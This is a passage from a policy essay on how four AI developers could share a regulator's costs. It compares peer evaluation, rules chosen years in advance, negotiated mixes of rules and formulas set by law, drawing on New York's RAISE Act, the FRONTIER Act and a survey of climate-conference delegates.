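|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 30.0% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| B | 60.0% | 29.5% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| C | 32.5% | 21.5% | 21.0% | 25.0% |
| D | 33.2% | 22.1% | 25.0% | 19.6% |
| Share of the whole bill | 45.8% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 11.9% |

The regulator gets its full $20 million even though the developers disagree about what is fair. No developer can lower its own bill by lying. It might lie to hurt a competitor, but because its own share and the total are both fixed, it can only raise one rival's bill by lowering another's.

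Collusion is a bigger danger. For example, A and B could secretly agree to each report that the other's share should be only a tenth of C's or D's.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 45.8% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 11.9% |
| A and B collude | 32.3% | 17.5% | 27.4% | 22.8% |

A and B together save about $4.4 million, and D's bill nearly doubles to $4.6 million. Neither A nor B could have gained anything alone. Once they have agreed, neither has a financial reason to back out, because its report doesn't affect its own bill. A secret deal to push costs onto competitors would probably break antitrust law, but the regulator would have to discover it first. Having more payers would help, because more developers would judge each pair and two colluders would have less influence.

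The developers must also know enough to judge one another. The method lets a party decline to judge some of the others, as long as every pair still has at least two judges. With four developers, the only judges for each pair are the two developers outside it, so no developer could decline, even if a rival kept its spending and training compute secret.

Some employers already use a version of this idea. *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* gives the example of Agility Scales, which enters colleagues' evaluations directly into its bonus formula. Colleagues see each other's work every day, but AI developers generally don't, so peer judgement would suit a testing pool better than a regulator's budget. Members of a pool know who wrote useful tests and who sent code that nobody could run, differences that are hard to value in money.

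### Choosing the rule before anyone knows its position

American and Chinese students nearly agreed on how to divide a cost once researchers disguised the two countries. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar idea famous as the "veil of ignorance", where people choose principles without knowing their place in society. Developers might agree on a rule more easily if they didn't know which of them was A and which was D.

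But a regulator can't disguise the figures of four well-known companies well enough to fool the companies themselves. If it circulated figures for "Company 1" to "Company 4", A would recognise itself as the one with 60% of the revenue. The regulator could instead ask a panel of outsiders to choose the rule from disguised figures. Anyone who follows the industry might still guess the names, and the disguise would have to leave out facts that may matter, such as which company had the most incidents.

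A better way to keep developers from favoring themselves is to have them choose the rule years in advance. In 2027 the four developers could choose the rule for 2032, when their ranks may have changed. If each thought it was equally likely to end up in any of the four positions, it would expect to pay 25% on average under every rule. None would then have a financial reason to prefer equal division to division by revenue. All four could also accept a good argument for the revenue rule, which is that it charges a developer most when it can best afford to pay.

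In reality, A will expect to stay near the top. Suppose it thinks it will be either first or last in 2032. It would expect to pay less under the revenue rule than under equal division only if it put its chance of being last above 59%. D would prefer equal division if it put its chance of being first above 41%. A little uncertainty won't change which rule A and D prefer, but it does reduce how much each expects to save by getting its preferred rule. If A thought it had a 30% chance of being last, its expected saving from equal division would drop from 35 percentage points to about 17.

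Under this method, a regulator has little to do except wait, but another rule is needed in the meantime. The method is most vulnerable in 2032, when everyone knows which developer is ahead. Whichever developer then has the largest share will ask the legislature to change the formula, and may have become rich enough to lobby effectively. Companies founded after 2027 will also complain, with some reason, that they never agreed to the formula.

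### Negotiating a mix of rules

The parties could also accept that no single rule will be adopted and bargain over how much weight to give each one. In *Negotiating Weights for Burden Sharing Rules among Heterogeneous Parties*, Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2014) surveyed delegates registered for the UN climate conferences in Cancún in 2010 and Durban in 2011 to find out whether they would accept such a mix. Each delegate divided 100 points among seven rules for sharing emission cuts and a space for other ideas.

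| Rule | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Polluter pays, based on current emissions | 19.3% |
| Polluter pays, based on emissions since 1990 | 18.8% |
| Ability to pay | 14.0% |
| Each of the other four rules | More than 10% |

The other rules were equal emissions per person, equal percentage cuts, and two that hold countries responsible for the emissions from producing what they consume. Fewer than 3% of delegates gave all their points to one rule, and more than 80% gave points to at least half of the rules.

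Self-interest still influenced the delegates. Those from Brazil, China and South Africa, whose emissions were growing fast, gave less weight to current emissions than delegates from most other developing countries. Delegates from richer countries also tended to choose fewer rules. But some weights went against apparent self-interest. EU delegates gave equal emissions per person a weight of 20.3%, though it would be expensive for Europe, while delegates from most developing countries gave it only 9.5%.

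These results are encouraging but weak evidence about a real negotiation. Only 329 of the 5,840 people contacted gave usable answers. People are also likely to fill in several boxes when a form has eight. Someone who spread the points evenly would give each box 12.5%, not far below the average for ability to pay. Most importantly, the delegates gave up nothing by being generous. Sixteen of them gave weights that didn't add up to 100, and the researchers could rescale the figures without harm because nobody had to pay based on them.

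For the four developers, a mix of half equal division and half revenue would give these bills, in millions of dollars.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Revenue | 12 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Half of each | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

A mix of rules always covers the cost, because each rule does. But if the regulator averages the weights that developers ask for, each developer has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose all four favour the half-and-half mix. If A asks for only equal division while the others answer honestly, that rule's weight rises from 50% to 62.5% and A's bill falls by almost $900,000.

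Open bargaining avoids the averaging but needs a voting rule. Kesternich and colleagues write that the economist Knut Wicksell wanted taxpayers to agree unanimously on public spending and how to pay for it, then relaxed this to a majority of three quarters, five sixths or nine tenths. With four developers, a three-quarters majority lets any three outvote the fourth, while either of the larger majorities gives every developer a veto.

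The fallback if they fail to agree matters even more. If the fallback is to charge by revenue, D has no reason to accept a mix that raises its bill from $200,000 to $2.6 million. If it is to divide the bill equally, A can refuse to pay more than $5 million. The regulator therefore influences the outcome just by choosing the fallback. It could also add a surcharge to everyone's bill until they agree, which would at least give all four a reason to settle quickly.

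Negotiators can also mix rules by applying each to a different kind of cost. Before the Kyoto climate conference, the EU did this to divide a planned 10% cut in emissions among its members. It applied an equal-rights rule to households and similar sources, allowed for existing heavy industry, and used renewable energy quotas for electricity. The final targets differed from the formula's results, but negotiators found the formula useful. AI developers might likewise find it easier to agree to split registration costs equally and research costs by revenue than to argue over whether a rule should have a weight of 40% or 60%.

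### Setting the formula by law

The most demanding remedy is for the state to choose the formula and calculate the shares itself. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies check their claims. This remedy requires less trust, because the developer supplies a figure, an auditor checks it, and the regulator calculates the share.

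New York's RAISE Act comes closest to such a system, but it contains only some of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | In the RAISE Act |
|---|---|
| Formula | "Pro rata", with no stated basis |
| Audit of the figures | None |
| Later correction of bills | None |
| Penalty for false figures | $1,000 a day until the developer corrects its registration statement |
| Regular review | A yearly report from 2028 that may recommend changes to the act |
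| Appeal | A hearing before a penalty, but none against the bill itself |

The department could fill most of these gaps by regulation.

**Audited figures.** If the formula counted only revenue from AI, accountants would have to check how the company had separated it from its other revenue. The audits in other AI laws cover safety, so an auditor could approve all of a developer's safety measures without checking the revenue figure used to set its fee. California's frameworks must cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), and the FRONTIER Act's annual auditor would check whether a developer follows its safety framework.

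The figures must also be recent. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to renew its registration statement every two years, or sooner after a material change. If the department took revenue from that statement and did not treat growth as a material change, a developer that doubled its revenue every year could, by the end of the two years, be paying a share based on a quarter of its current revenue.

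The department that runs the RAISE Act already charges cryptocurrency companies in estimated quarterly instalments and settles the difference at the end of the year, as CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* explains. Each company pays one part for the basic cost of examinations and another based on measures of its size, such as the currency it holds for customers.

The same method would suit AI developers. Suppose the department expects to spend $20 million and D had 1% of last year's revenue. D pays $50,000 a quarter. By the end of the year, the department has spent only $18 million, but D's share of revenue has grown to 2%. D owes $360,000 for the year and has already paid $200,000, so it must pay another $160,000. The department can begin collecting before the final accounts arrive, and a fast-growing developer can delay only part of its payment, and only for a short time.

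**Penalties.** If B reported revenue of $20 billion instead of $30 billion, its bill would fall from $6 million to about $4.4 million, and the other three would unknowingly pay the difference. If the department discovered this after a year, the penalty of $1,000 a day would come to $365,000. The attorney general might also seek up to $1 million for a first non-compliant document. Even if B had to repay the $1.6 million on top of both penalties, lying would save it money on average if its chance of being caught was below 53%.

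Other laws against fraud would still apply, and few finance directors would risk prosecution to save $1.6 million. But the penalty should grow with the amount at stake. If a developer had to pay four times what it saved by lying, a 25% chance of discovery would remove the expected gain. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer that defied an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. That maximum is a thousand times the daily penalty for not paying the fee.

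**Review.** The RAISE Act's yearly report goes to the governor and legislative leaders, who could use it to amend the law. If the department sets the formula by regulation, it can change the formula without new legislation. Frequent changes would invite frequent lobbying, so a review every three years seems enough. Each change could take effect two or three years after it is adopted, so that developers are less sure who will gain from it while it is being decided.

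The FRONTIER Act requires reviews of its thresholds but has no fee formula. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so Congress could still add a formula. One based on size would fit the bill's tiers.

A developer that thinks its New York bill is wrong could probably challenge it under the state's general law on agency decisions, but a quick appeal within the department would be cheaper for everyone. The developer should have to pay the bill before contesting it, because otherwise A could withhold 60% of the regulator's income until the case ended.

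The FRONTIER Act gives developers an expedited hearing and then access to the federal courts, but only to challenge emergency orders. At that hearing the Commerce Secretary must justify the order, which is right when the government wants to stop a company's work. In a dispute over a fee, the developer holds the records, so it should have to show that the figure is wrong. If the developer wins, the other developers owe more. A short deadline for appeals would let the department settle all four bills together instead of reopening them one at a time.

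When the law sets shares by formula, each developer will still lobby for the formula that gives it the smallest share. But that debate takes place in public and ends when the legislature or the department decides. After that, a developer can lower its share only by changing its figures, which an auditor can check.
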